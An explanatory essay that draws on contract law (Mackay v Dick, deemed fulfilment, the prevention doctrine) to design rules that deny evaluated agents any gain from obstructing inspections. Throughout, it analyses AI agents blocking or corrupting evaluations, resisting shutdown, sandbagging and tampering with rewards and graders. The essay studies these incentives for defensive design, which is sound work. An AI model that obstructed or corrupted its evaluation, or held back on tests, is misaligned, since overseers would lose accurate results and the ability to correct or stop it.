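# Denying agents any benefit from obstructing the people who evaluate them

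## The problem of a test that the tested party can block

Many arrangements make a payment, a score or a permission depend on a test. A buyer pays for a machine if it passes a trial, a drug company may sell what its factory makes as long as the factory passes inspections, and a developer keeps an AI system running as long as evaluations find no serious problems. The party under test can usually influence whether the test takes place and how it turns out. If it expects to lose by the test, it may gain by obstructing it. Contract law has long had rules against profiting in this way. In Mackay v Dick (1881), for example, the House of Lords made a buyer pay for a digging machine after he had failed to give it the agreed trial. AI safety researchers have worked on much the same problem since at least 2015.

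The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories, and a manufacturer with something to hide has a reason to obstruct the inspection. Under a 2012 statute, a drug therefore counts as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspectors in. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples, such as leaving an investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents. The agency does consider reasonable explanations. Because the drug counts as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with it, the manufacturer has little to gain by keeping inspectors out.

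### The vocabulary

The agent is the party whose work or conduct is being evaluated and who acts to raise its own score. It can be a contractor, a company or a computer program. The evaluator is the person or body with the right to test, score, correct or stop the agent.

A condition is an event on which a payment, a score or a shutdown depends, and it must be uncertain. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, describes an architect who borrows from a bank and agrees that it will receive one of her properties when she dies. Her death is not a condition, because it is certain to happen. Similarly, an agent would have no reason to block an inspection that every job was sure to pass.

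The expected value of an uncertain score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5. A counterfactual result is the result an evaluation would have given if nobody had interfered. A student who says "I would have passed if the exam had gone ahead" is claiming a counterfactual result. The interference has often destroyed the evidence for such claims.

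### Preventing, bringing about and corrupting

Obstruction means wrongfully stopping an evaluation or other condition from taking its course, either by preventing the test or by bringing about a favourable event. Under the UNIDROIT rules, a party that prevents a condition from being fulfilled, contrary to good faith or its duty to co-operate, may not rely on the condition's failure, and a party that brings one about in the same way may not rely on its fulfilment. In the official commentary's example, B agrees to license software to A if a software engineer approves it. If B regrets the bargain and bribes the engineer to refuse, B must perform the contract anyway. If B instead bribes him to approve software about which he has professional misgivings, B cannot hold A to the deal.

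An AI system with a shutdown button could have an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it. The paper shows that a system which maximises its expected score will give up some of that score to make a press less likely if shutdown scores too low. If shutdown scores too high, it will give up some score to make a press more likely, perhaps by doing something alarming enough that its programmers press the button.

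Corrupting a result means letting the test go ahead but making its result unreliable. Both of the engineer's bribed verdicts are examples. The contract rule distinguishes them by what happened to the condition, whereas an evaluator would mainly want to know that the report is worthless. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the rule that computes the reward from tampering with the information that reaches it. It excludes gaming, in which the agent scores well by unintended means without touching the measuring apparatus. Human judges are part of that apparatus. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that when an agent both learns from people's feedback and maximises what it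 learns, the feedback becomes a target for it to influence.

An agent can also spoil a result by trying less hard. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that values its future deployment and can choose to perform below its ability on an evaluation. The agent does its best when the result doesn't affect later control. The more the result affects that control, the stronger the agent's incentive to hold back, even on the same test.

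When an inspection is blocked, the evaluator knows that there is no result. If the inspection is corrupted instead, the evaluator has a result and believes it, so a rule that applies only to missing tests will never be invoked.

### A running case

A small example with round numbers lets us compare legal and formal solutions. A job adds 10 to the agent's score if it goes through. There is a 40% chance that the job has a fault, and at first the agent does not know whether it does. An inspection finds any fault and stops the faulty job, which then scores 0. A faulty job that goes through is a loss of 20 for the evaluators. Blocking the inspection lowers the agent's score by 1.

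| The agent's choice | Score if the job is sound (60%) | Score if the job is faulty (40%) | Agent's expected score | Evaluators' expected loss from faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the inspection | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Block the inspection | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Allowing the inspection is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to the agent. Blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, because the job always goes through without an inspection and obstructing takes 1 off the agent's score. The gross gain from obstructing, before that deduction, is 10 − 6 = 4, and the net gain is 3. The agent's score does not include the evaluators' expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

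An agent can have a reason to block a test even if it has no malice or instinct of self-preservation. Under the criterion Everitt and colleagues use, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Blocking meets both conditions here. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a remark by co-author Stuart Russell about a robot on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that cares only about coffee therefore has a reason to keep people away from its off switch.

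The figures change if the agent examines its own work first. An agent that finds the job sound scores 10 with the inspection and 9 without it, so it has no reason to block. An agent that finds a fault scores 0 with the inspection and 9 without it, so its gross gain rises from 4 to 10. The agents that block are then the ones that found a fault, so a blocked inspection is some evidence that the job is faulty. What a bad performer stands to lose also affects which tests are worth running. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), an economic model of workers on probation who can manipulate the evidence about themselves, finds that a test that can only expose failure is attractive when an unsuitable worker has little to lose by failing it. In that model, the threat of manipulation affects the monitoring even when nobody manipulates anything.

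### Why a better reward for good work does not help

Raising an agent's reward for good results gives it more reason to obstruct inspection. If a job that goes through scores R, the chance of a fault is q and blocking the inspection takes c off the score, the agent's expected gain from blocking is qR − c. Suppose q is 40% and c is 1. Doubling R from 10 to 20 raises the gain from 3 to 7, because the agent can now expect 12 if it allows the inspection and 19 if it blocks it. Blocking leaves the agent worse off only when R is below 2.5.

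A larger reward might make the agent more careful, which would help, but it also raises the standard of care needed. At a reward of 10, the chance of a fault has to fall below 10% before blocking is a losing move; at 20, it has to fall below 5%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for paying long-lived AI assistants according to verified results, concedes that whatever makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it more to lose from termination. Such an incentive makes the agent more responsive to its employer's measurements but does not make those measurements correct.

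A bonus that the agent collects only after actually passing an inspection works better. In the running example, blocking the inspection yields 9, and a bonus of 5 makes allowing it equally good, since 0.6 × 15 = 9. Any larger bonus makes allowing it the better choice. But this works only on an agent that does not know about the fault, because one that does know still expects 0 from the inspection and 9 from blocking it.

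The evaluators could instead raise the score for a job that the inspection stops. Allowing the inspection would then be worth 6 plus 40% of that score, which reaches 9 when a stopped job scores 7.5. Below 7.5 the agent does better by blocking, which is the threshold that Soares and colleagues derived, applied to the running case. A score that is too high creates the opposite problem by giving the agent a reason to cause a stop. If a stopped job scored 12, honest work would be worth 10.8, but an agent that could plant a fault by giving up 1 point would get 11. The technique of utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's utility so that it expects the same value whether or not the stop occurs, is meant to avoid both errors.

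### Removing the benefit, punishing, and giving a motive to cooperate

People who want to stop obstruction can have different aims, the most modest of which is to make it worthless. In the running case, that means removing the gross gain of 4, so that a job whose inspection the agent blocked scores 6 instead of 10. After subtracting the effort of blocking, the agent has 5, compared with 6 if it had let the inspector in, so it loses only the effort it wasted.

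American courts draw a similar line. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had contested an order to repay more than $3 million from a penny-stock scheme (Newsday, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, did not have to show that investors had lost money. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of SEC's Disgorgement Authority in Sripetch v. SEC*, the Court said such an order returns the wrongdoer to his earlier position by taking away his unjust gains, and warned the regulator not to seek penalties under the name of disgorgement. By this measure, the right amount to take from the agent in the running case is the 4 it gained, whatever the evaluators may have lost. Scoring the blocked job at 0 would take away 10, of which 6 would be a penalty.

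The design of a test can also remove the benefit of obstruction. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, tampering with the grader never raised a score because the checks ran on a clean copy of the code.

There is a good argument for punishment, which takes away more than the agent gained. Removing the benefit works only when the evaluator finds out who was responsible for the missing test. If that happens a quarter of the time, a blocked job is still worth 8 to the agent on average, well above 6. Removal alone deters obstruction only if the evaluator catches more than three cases in four. A fine subtracted from the original scores can make up for poor detection, but if the evaluator catches only one case in four, the fine would have to exceed 12.

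In *Detection Avoidance*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) objects to relying on fines. A heavier penalty for fraud discourages fraud but gives those who still commit it more reason to hide it. A penalty for the cover-up then gives them more reason to hide the cover-up, and so on without end. Sanchirico would keep some penalties but put more weight on investigative procedures that reduce the benefit of each hour spent on concealment. Soares and colleagues similarly worry that penalizing an AI agent for blocking its shutdown button gives it an incentive to search for ways to stay on that fall outside its designers' definition of blocking. They think building a system that runs such a search is a mistake, even if the search is likely to fail.

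The most ambitious aim is an agent that wants the evaluation. Suppose the agent's score counted a faulty job that went through at −20, the evaluators' own figure, instead of +10. Blocking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1 = −3, and the inspection would still be worth 6. The off-switch game gets a comparable result with an agent that is unsure what people want and treats their decision to stop it as information. An agent that wants the evaluation also has a reason to report that the inspector's instruments are faulty, whereas one that merely gains nothing from blocking will let the inspector in but has no reason to mention the fault. Soares and colleagues include reporting or repairing broken safety measures in what they ask of a corrigible system.

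### The order of decisions

Someone designing a rule against obstruction must first define obstruction, because every remedy depends on that definition. A factory that makes an FDA investigator put on sterile clothing before entering delays the inspection, but no sensible rule would hold the factory accountable for that. The designer must then choose a remedy, which determines how much the designer has to know. The designer can set a flat fine without judging how the inspection would have turned out. The figure of 6 depends on such a judgment, because it assumes a 40% chance of a fault. If the agent's carelessness had actually raised that chance to 70%, the figure should be 3. A designer who wants only to remove the benefit of obstruction must therefore find a way to supply the missing result.

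The designer of an artificial agent must then choose whether to leave the rule outside the agent, as a contract or a regulation does, or build it into what the agent maximises by one of the formal schemes. The designer must also be willing to stick to the rule. *Dynamic Test Design* points out that a manager may abandon an announced evaluation policy rather than prolong a costly probation, and an agent that foresees this has less reason to take the announcement seriously. The designer then has to apply the rule to the agent's training rewards and finally check, on jobs with faults the evaluators already know about, that blocking no longer benefits the agent.

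## What the law does when a party prevents a condition

### The Roman rule

Roman law treated a condition as fulfilled if a person with an interest in its failure prevented its fulfilment. Lawyers call this deemed fulfilment. The jurist Ulpian described the rule as settled law in the early third century, and the emperor Justinian's compilers later included the passage in the Digest (50.17.161), their collection of legal writings. Ulpian applied the rule to wills that freed slaves, left legacies or appointed heirs, and to formal promises when the promisor's own act kept the other party from meeting the condition.

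Suppose a will frees a slave on condition that he pays the heir ten gold coins, but the heir refuses the money because he would rather keep the slave. Under the Roman rule, the slave still goes free. If a judge looked only at whether the slave had paid, the heir would profit from his own refusal.

The rule applies only when the person who prevents the condition has an interest in its not being fulfilled (*cujus interest conditionem non impleri*, in the Latin text Wharton quotes in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*). A slave who threw his own coins into a river could not claim his freedom on the ground that he had prevented the condition. A designer who copies the rule can easily leave out this restriction, and an agent under test would then profit from the omission.

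Two other passages in the Digest lead to the same outcome by different reasoning. The first treats a condition as fulfilled if it failed because of the person who would have owed something under it. Under the second, a person who owes something conditionally and prevents the condition still owes it, so a judge can apply this rule without pretending that the condition was fulfilled. Lord Shand quoted both passages, by way of the French jurist Pothier, in *Dick & Stevenson v. Mackay* (1880), when the steam-digger case was before the Court of Session, Scotland's senior civil court.

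### The steam digger

In September 1876 John Mackay, a railway contractor with a cutting to dig at Carfin in Lanarkshire, agreed to buy a steam digger from the engineers Dick & Stevenson for £1,115. The machine had to dig at least 350 cubic yards of clay or other soft material and load it into waggons in a ten-hour day. Mackay could return it if it fell short after a fair trial "on a properly opened-up face". The face is the wall of earth that the machine digs into, and it has to be high and wide enough for the machine to work at full capacity.

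The parties planned to hold the trial before February 1877, but the makers had not finished the machine, and Mackay did not start opening up his cutting until August. The digger first worked at Garriongill, another of Mackay's cuttings, from March to May 1878. It broke down several times and never dug the agreed quantity. The makers blamed weak rails and a careless operator, and Mackay blamed the machine. The makers strengthened it and reassembled it at Carfin, where it was ready on 9 September, but the face there was clearly too small. Within a day or two a serious crack appeared in the machine, or an old one came to light, and Mackay refused to buy it or give it any further trial. The makers asked repeatedly for a proper face but never got one.

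The makers sued Mackay for the price. The first judge decided for the makers, the second for Mackay, and the Court of Session for the makers by three to one. Mackay appealed to the House of Lords, which unanimously decided for the makers in March 1881. The decision is titled *Dick & Stevenson v. Mackay*, but lawyers usually cite it as *Mackay v Dick*.

None of these judges knew whether the digger could do the work. The majority in the Court of Session thought the evidence unclear, and Lord Shand regretted that the decision did not depend on the machine's merits. Mackay still had to pay the full price with interest. His only obstruction was failing to dig a face, so a rule against active interference alone would not have applied to him.

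### Two routes to the same payment

Lord Blackburn and Lord Watson both gave reasons for dismissing the appeal, and they read the contract differently.

Lord Blackburn started from a general rule that when the parties to a written contract agree on something that needs both of them, each agrees to do whatever is necessary on his side, even if the contract does not mention it. He took the rule from a case of 1469. A brazier in Norwich had given a bond that would be void if the men of Mildenhall brought him their great bell, the bell was weighed and put in the fire in front of them, and he recast it in tune with their other bells. When they sued him on the bond, he pleaded that nobody had weighed the bell or put it in the fire. The judges rejected the plea because those tasks were his part of the job. One of them thought that anybody could have weighed the bell, but agreed that putting it in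 the fire was up to the brazier.

By the same reasoning, the makers had to bring the digger to Carfin and work it, and Mackay had to give them a suitable place to do so. Lord Blackburn read the contract as obliging Mackay to keep a machine he had received unless it failed a fair test. Mackay's own default had prevented a fair test, so the digger could not fail one, and he had to keep it and pay for it.

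This argument relies only on what happened: Mackay received the machine, it did not fail a fair test, and he was the reason no fair test took place. Lord Blackburn did not have to adopt the fiction that the digger would have passed, because on his reading the price did not depend on a pass.

On Lord Watson's reading, the makers were entitled to the price only if the digger dug the required amount at a proper face, and it had not done so. He held that, since Mackay was to blame, the makers "must be taken to have fulfilled the condition". He relied on a Scottish textbook, Bell's *Principles*, which had borrowed the doctrine from Roman law. This reasoning involves a fiction, because Lord Watson treated as a fact something that had not happened. The results at Garriongill also gave some reason to doubt that it would have happened.

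The choice of route affects what evidence counts. Mackay argued that the earlier trials had already shown the machine to be inadequate. Lord Watson called this irrelevant because the law had to treat the machine as having passed. He allowed a possible exception for a machine so plainly deficient that its makers could not have offered it in good faith. Lord Blackburn was more open to such evidence. He agreed that if Mackay had properly pleaded that the machine was not in substance what he had ordered, the lower court should have made findings on it. Mackay had not, so the point remained undecided.

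Lord Watson also rejected the argument that the test existed only to protect the buyer. The makers of a new kind of machine had their own reason to want a simple and definite test, since without one they would have to argue about the machine's quality in court. Similarly, an AI developer whose system is safe loses something if a regulator never tests it.

A breach of Lord Blackburn's duty to cooperate will not always entitle the other party to the full price. If a contract makes payment depend on passing a test, a buyer who prevents the test breaches the duty and owes damages, and the amount depends partly on the chance of a pass. Suppose the evaluators in the running case had promised the agent 10 for a job that passed inspection, then refused to inspect it to save the money. Deemed fulfilment would give the agent 10, while damages that reflected its 60% chance of passing would give it 6.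 Hausfeld's *King Crude* notes that the duty to cooperate is uncontroversial. Deemed fulfilment, however, is not part of English law, as the UK Supreme Court held in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025).

### The German rule

Section 162 of the German Civil Code contains both deemed fulfilment and the converse rule. Under its first paragraph, if the party who would be disadvantaged by a condition's fulfilment prevents it in bad faith, the condition counts as satisfied. Under the second, if the party who would benefit from the fulfilment brings it about in bad faith, the condition counts as not satisfied. For example, a man who is due a payment if a barn burns down gets nothing if he sets fire to the barn himself.

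Finkenauer (2012) writes in *Condition and Time Term* that the purpose is to stop a party from interfering in bad faith with the natural course of events. He found both rules in the Greek code as well, but only the rule about prevention in the Swiss, Spanish and Italian codes. In Austria and Scotland, court decisions had established both. English and Irish courts reached similar results by treating such conduct as the breach of an unwritten term, which is close to Lord Blackburn's method.

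Section 162 has the advantage of giving a definite result once a judge finds that a party prevented the condition in bad faith. The judge, or a designer who borrows the wording, still has to work out several things, including what bad faith means. A factory that loses its records through carelessness has prevented an inspection as effectively as one that burned them, but "bad faith" does not obviously cover carelessness. The wording also does not settle what happens if the condition would have failed anyway. American courts treat that as a question of causation, separate from whether the conduct was wrongful.

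Another difficulty is that the deemed result is all or nothing. This works when the condition is that a digger moves 350 cubic yards. But many payments and most scores are graded, and treating the condition as satisfied then does not settle how large the payment should be. Scottish Legal News' *Outer House orders proof in £1m dispute over deferred payouts* (June 2026) describes a Scottish case in which three people had sold their shares in a company for an initial sum plus up to £1.1 million more, depending on the company's performance. They alleged that the buyer had failed to give them the accounts they needed to work out what it owed, and they asked for the maximum. The judge refused to award it outright and ordered a hearing of the evidence.

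### "May not rely"

Like section 162, the UNIDROIT Principles cover both preventing a condition and bringing one about, but their drafters deliberately chose not to deem the condition fulfilled or unfulfilled. Instead, a party that wrongfully interferes "may not rely" on the outcome.

Fauvarque-Cosson, who drafted the chapter, explained the choice in a working paper, *Draft Chapter on Conditional Obligations* (2009). Some earlier European model rules had used the words "deemed to be fulfilled", which readers could take to mean that the parties must always carry out the contract, even though they often cannot. If a seller in bad faith fails to obtain an export licence, treating the licence as granted does not make the export legal, so the buyer can only claim damages. The working group also wanted to give the innocent party a choice. Suppose a customer bribes an engineer to reject software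 that the customer has agreed to license. If the law deems the engineer to have approved it, both sides must go ahead. Under the UNIDROIT wording, the supplier can insist on the contract or walk away and claim damages, and after the bribe it may well not want to deal with the customer again.

Fauvarque-Cosson proposed considering how likely the condition was to be fulfilled when setting damages. If it would probably have failed anyway, the innocent party should receive only partial compensation. She admitted that likely and unlikely conditions can be hard to tell apart. UNIDROIT's official commentary does not include this proposal and leaves remedies to the contract, the general rules and the circumstances. It adds that the article imposes no duty to make every reasonable effort to bring a condition about, so a party can be unhelpful up to a point without losing the right to rely on the result.

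The wording is flexible because it settles so little. In the running case, it would stop an agent that blocked the inspection from arguing that nobody had found a fault. The evaluators would still have to decide whether to score the job at 0 or 6, or to hold a late inspection. Two companies can negotiate about that or ask an arbitrator, but training a program requires a score, so its designer would have to add a rule for calculating one. There is also little case law to learn from. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, part of a database of decisions on the Principles, lists no cases under the article.

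### When the party under test obstructs

In Mackay v Dick, the evaluator, Mackay, had the right to test the makers' digger but obstructed the test, and Lord Watson treated it as passed. In the running case, the agent obstructs the test of its own work. If a designer copied the Scottish result as "a prevented test counts as passed", an agent that blocked the inspection would receive the 10 it was trying to get.

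The way to avoid this mistake is to treat the outcome that the obstructing party was trying to prevent as having happened. Mackay was trying to prevent a pass, because a pass would have required him to pay. The agent is trying to prevent a finding that the job is faulty, so a test that it blocks counts as failed.

Section 162 leads to the same answer if one describes the condition correctly. In the running case, the job goes through and scores 10 unless an inspection finds a fault. The condition is that the inspection finds a fault, which would disadvantage the agent. If the agent prevents this in bad faith, the condition counts as satisfied and the job scores 0. Blocking also takes 1 point from the agent, leaving it with −1, compared with 6 if it had allowed the inspection. An agent that already knows of a fault also gains nothing by blocking, since it can expect 0 with the inspection and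 −1 without it. This assumes that the evaluators notice the obstruction. If they notice only after a faulty job has gone through, the score of 0 does not undo their loss of 20.

UNIDROIT gives an example with the same structure. A company hires earth-moving equipment at a favourable rate until it acquires its own, then turns down very attractive offers of equipment to keep paying the low rate. It may not rely on the fact that it has not acquired any. The company is in the agent's position, although no test is involved, because it prevents the event that would end its benefit.

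A designer can also reverse the condition, so that the job is accepted only if it passes an inspection. An agent that blocks the inspection then gets no score, and no special rule is needed. Ordinary contract law works this way. Wharton notes that a party who claims payment for meeting a condition has to prove that it met it. But this wording lets the evaluators gain from a missing test, because they can withhold the score by never holding the inspection, so the agent needs the protection that the digger's makers got.

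Each side can also bring about the result it wants. In one UNIDROIT illustration, a supplier, the party being tested, bribes an engineer to approve its software. The same commentary gives an example from the evaluator's side, in which a company's contract with a sales representative ends if sales have not reached €1,000,000 by the end of the second year. The company finds someone cheaper and withholds supplies so that the representative misses the target. The company cannot then treat the contract as having ended.

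| Who interferes | What that party does | How to treat the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Prevents a test that the agent might have passed | As a pass | Mackay provides no proper face |
| Evaluator | Brings about a failure | As no failure | The company withholds supplies from its sales representative |
| Agent | Prevents a test that it might have failed | As a failure | The agent in the running case blocks the inspection |
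| Agent | Brings about a pass | As no pass | The supplier bribes the engineer to approve its software |

An agent could get around all four rows by letting the test go ahead but making the result useless beforehand, for instance by sending the job out before the inspector arrives. Under a separate legal rule, a party may not act in bad faith while a condition is pending to damage the rights the other side will have if the condition is fulfilled. UNIDROIT assumes in its commentary that preventing such conduct is generally better than curing its effects, which is surely right for a faulty job that has already gone out.

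Treating a blocked test as failed is a fiction, just as Lord Watson's treating it as passed was. In the running case, an agent that blocks without having checked its work has a sound job 60% of the time, so recording all these jobs as faulty would overstate the agent's error rate in any estimate based on the records. An adverse inference, by contrast, is a conclusion about what the missing evidence would have shown. A designer who dislikes the fiction can follow Lord Blackburn and make cooperation with the inspection a duty. An agent that breaks the duty then gets no score, and nobody has to make a claim about the quality of the job. US drug law does something in between when it counts a drug as adulterated because the factory refused an inspection.

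The makers in Mackay v Dick also refused a test at one point. The first judge to hear the case suggested that a neutral expert test the digger after all. Mackay agreed and later repeated the offer formally, proposing that the loser bear the cost. The makers refused unless Mackay paid for everything whatever the result, and they put the cost at £700 or more, well over half the price of the machine. The second judge counted this refusal against them when he decided for Mackay, and Lord Deas, who dissented in the Court of Session, also thought they should have accepted. But Lord Shand did not think it unreasonable of them to refuse to risk so much more money on a trial that Mackay could have given them cheaply the year before. In September 1878 the digger had been standing at the cutting in working order, and a trial would have required only some more digging in front of it. By the time of the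 offer it had spent a winter in the rain, parts of it had rusted, and the makers would have had to take it back to their workshop before anyone could test it.

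## Deciding what counts as obstruction

A rule against every influence on the evaluator would cover sabotage, but also doing the work well, pointing out that the inspector's gauge is broken, and tripping over the power cable. In contract cases, courts therefore ask whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it caused the condition to fail, and whether the contract allowed it. American lawyers call their version of the rule against benefiting from obstruction the prevention doctrine. Its best-known wordings are in the Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many judges follow although no legislature enacted it.

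### Whether the conduct was wrongful

In 1969 Security National, a Utah insurance company, agreed to buy a smaller insurer in Arizona. The seller had to send a statement listing every way in which his warranties were untrue, and the sale could close only if the buyer approved it. He disclosed unpaid tax of $3,000, missing title insurance on two of five plots of land, and a debt of $31,500 with no reserves to cover it. The buyer refused to approve the statement, the deadline passed, and the buyer argued that the seller had prevented the sale from closing. Ogg (1973), writing for the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Sec. Nat'l Life Ins. v. Pre-Need Camelback Plan, Inc*, rejected that argument. Prevention counts only if it is unjustified, wrongful and outside what the agreement authorised, and this agreement had required the seller to make the disclosures.

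An agent that reports a broken gauge may lead the evaluator to call off the inspection, but a rule that counted the report as obstruction would give agents a reason not to report faults.

The 1981 edition of the Restatement makes wrongfulness more definite by requiring a breach. Section 245, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces with its official comments, applies only if a party's failure to cooperate breaches a duty. The contract can impose the duty, or a court can supply it, for example as part of the general duty of good faith. There is no breach if the other party took the risk of non-cooperation or if the failure was justifiable.

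The Court of Appeal in Victoria, Australia, took a similar view in Bensons v Key Infrastructure (2021). Key Infrastructure had agreed to get a planning permit for a site in Melbourne by 31 December 2016, for a fee of 2 million Australian dollars. When the council had issued no permit by May, the company applied to a tribunal. Bensons, the developer, wrote the same day that any such application would breach their contract. This was wrong, but Key Infrastructure withdrew its application and did not file again until July. The permit arrived on 6 February 2017. Wood, Hey and Xuereb (2021) recount in *Applying the prevention principle and the implied duty to cooperate* that the trial judge held that Bensons had prevented the permit from arriving in time. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Bensons had no duty to play an active part in the application, and that its mistaken letter neither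 broke the duty to cooperate nor stopped Key Infrastructure from obtaining the permit. Key Infrastructure had to refund the instalments it had received.

According to Mallesons' *What is the prevention principle*, the court required that the conduct breach an express or implied term, deprive the other party of a substantial chance to perform, and cause the failure to perform on time or at all. The breach requirement decided this close case. Key Infrastructure lost 50 days between its two applications and the permit was 37 days late, so a judge who considered only the timing might well have blamed the letter.

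Not all Australian courts require a breach. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, and Stephenson, Nandacumaran and Frith, in *Australian Case Law Developments*, report that appellate decisions now conflict. They think it would be incorrect to use Bensons to narrow the principle. In a 2026 case, two companies had agreed to lease parts of a Melbourne building, on condition that they and the landlord agreed on plans for the works by a deadline. They did not agree in time, and the landlord ended the deal. The condition required the landlord's agreement, so the landlord could have made it fail by refusing to agree. Moshinsky (2026), in *Pheonix A Pty Ltd v Spring UT Pty Ltd*, found that the landlord had not breached its duties to make reasonable efforts and to cooperate, and could therefore rely on the missing agreement.

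Requiring a breach of duty before conduct counts as obstruction lets an agent know in advance what it must not do. The drawback is that the rule's designer has to write the duties down.

### Whether the conduct caused the condition to fail

Section 295 of the 1932 Restatement excused a condition if one party prevented or hindered it and it "would have occurred" otherwise. The newer section 245 requires only that the breach "contributes materially" to the condition's failure to occur. In *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc* (1986), the California Court of Appeal treated the newer section as superseding the older one.

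The official comments illustrate the difference with the sale of a factory. The buyer promises a bonus of $100,000 if the first year's profits exceed a stated amount, but after six months he resells the factory to someone who dismantles it, so nobody can know what the profits would have been. If the resale was a breach of good faith, the seller can recover the bonus unless the buyer proves that the factory would have missed the target. In another example, a man promises his future wife $100,000 if she outlives him and later shoots them both. She dies first, and her estate can claim the money without showing that she would otherwise have survived him.

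The newer wording therefore keeps the counterfactual question but places the burden of proof on the party in breach. That party usually caused the evidence to be missing, and it often knows more about what the evidence would have been.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the rule to a $550 million purchase in Snow Phipps v KCAKE (2021). Affiliates of the private equity firm Kohlberg had agreed in March 2020 to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, and then tried to get out of the deal. The sellers could force them to complete it only if lenders had provided the money, which they had not. The court found that the buyers had breached their duty to use reasonable best efforts to obtain the loans. The buyers then had to show that the lenders would not have provided the money even with those efforts. They could not, so the court ordered them to complete the purchase.

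In the running case, the condition is that the inspection finds a fault. Suppose the agent blocks the inspection without having checked its work. Under the 1932 wording, the evaluators would have to show that the inspection would have found a fault. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a 40% chance of a fault would not be enough. An agent could then get away with blocking the inspection of every job whose chance of a fault was below half.

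Under the 1981 wording, the agent would have to show that the inspection would have found nothing. It could point out that 60% of such jobs are sound. Judges are often reluctant to decide a case on a rate alone, but a program that computes scores may have no other evidence. In that case, shifting the burden will achieve little unless the designer also raises the standard of proof. If the agent had to show a 95% chance that the job was sound, for example, it would need to have checked its work and kept the evidence.

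### Whether the contract allowed it

Parties can agree to let one of them obstruct. In *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC* (2012), two investors had set up a company to buy a Florida hotel and then fallen out. Chetrit agreed to buy out Thor. It had to return Thor's deposit and pay $6.25 million at once, which Thor could keep even if the purchase collapsed because the company defaulted. It would owe another $6.25 million when the purchase closed or the company assigned the contract to an outsider. The company then refused to close, and a court had found in related litigation that it had no lawful excuse. Thor claimed the second $6.25 million, arguing that the other side had prevented the closing. The New York appeals court rejected the claim because the parties had provided for default in the first payment but not in the second, and so had "contracted around the prevention doctrine".

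The decision should worry anyone who writes rules for agents piecemeal. If an evaluator's rules cancel the score of an agent that delays an inspection but do not mention withholding records, a reader could take the omission as permission to withhold them.

Parties can also opt out more openly. Clayton Utz's *Major Projects & Construction 5 Minute Fix 72* describes an Australian contract that gave a company "absolute discretion" over whether to extend a deadline. The court read this as excluding the principle. Mallesons explain that, more often, a contract moves the deadline whenever one party delays the other. An evaluator could likewise postpone releasing a job for as long as the agent holds up the inspection.

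### The running case as a causal diagram

Formal definitions of influence rely on a model of cause and effect, whereas courts rely on duties. A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. One variable is the agent's decision and another is the utility, or score, that the agent tries to maximise. The running case adds three more: whether the job has a fault, whether a working inspection takes place before the job goes out ("inspection"), and whether that inspection finds a fault ("finding").

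The main path runs from the decision to the inspection, then to the finding, then to the score. Another arrow runs from the fault to the finding, because an inspection cannot find a fault that does not exist. A third runs directly from the decision to the score, because blocking lowers the score by 1 point.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its expected score would change when a decision affected X while everything else stayed as it was. Formally, E[U_{X_d}] must differ from E[U] under every optimal policy, where U is the score and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had made some decision d.

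The agent's best decision in the running case is to block, which gives it an expected score of 9. If the inspection took place as if the agent had allowed it, but 1 was still subtracted for blocking, the expected score would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5. Since 5 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the inspection. The difference of 4 is the gross gain from obstruction.

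A designer can look for such incentives before knowing the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is, and it helps only if its arrows are correct.

An agent can also have a control incentive without acting on it. If blocking took 5 points off the agent's score instead of 1, the agent would score 5 by blocking and 6 by allowing the inspection, so it would do better to allow it. It would still have a control incentive, because its score would rise from 6 to 10 if the inspection didn't happen for some other reason. The definition is useful for finding temptations in a design, but a rule that punished agents for having the incentive would punish some that had allowed the inspection.

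Judging a particular act requires something closer to intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person who intends an effect would not act if the effect were going to happen anyway. To test whether an agent intended to affect a variable, they hold it at the value the act would give it and check whether some alternative then becomes at least as good as the act. If one does, and holding a smaller set of variables fixed would not have been enough, the agent intended to affect that variable.

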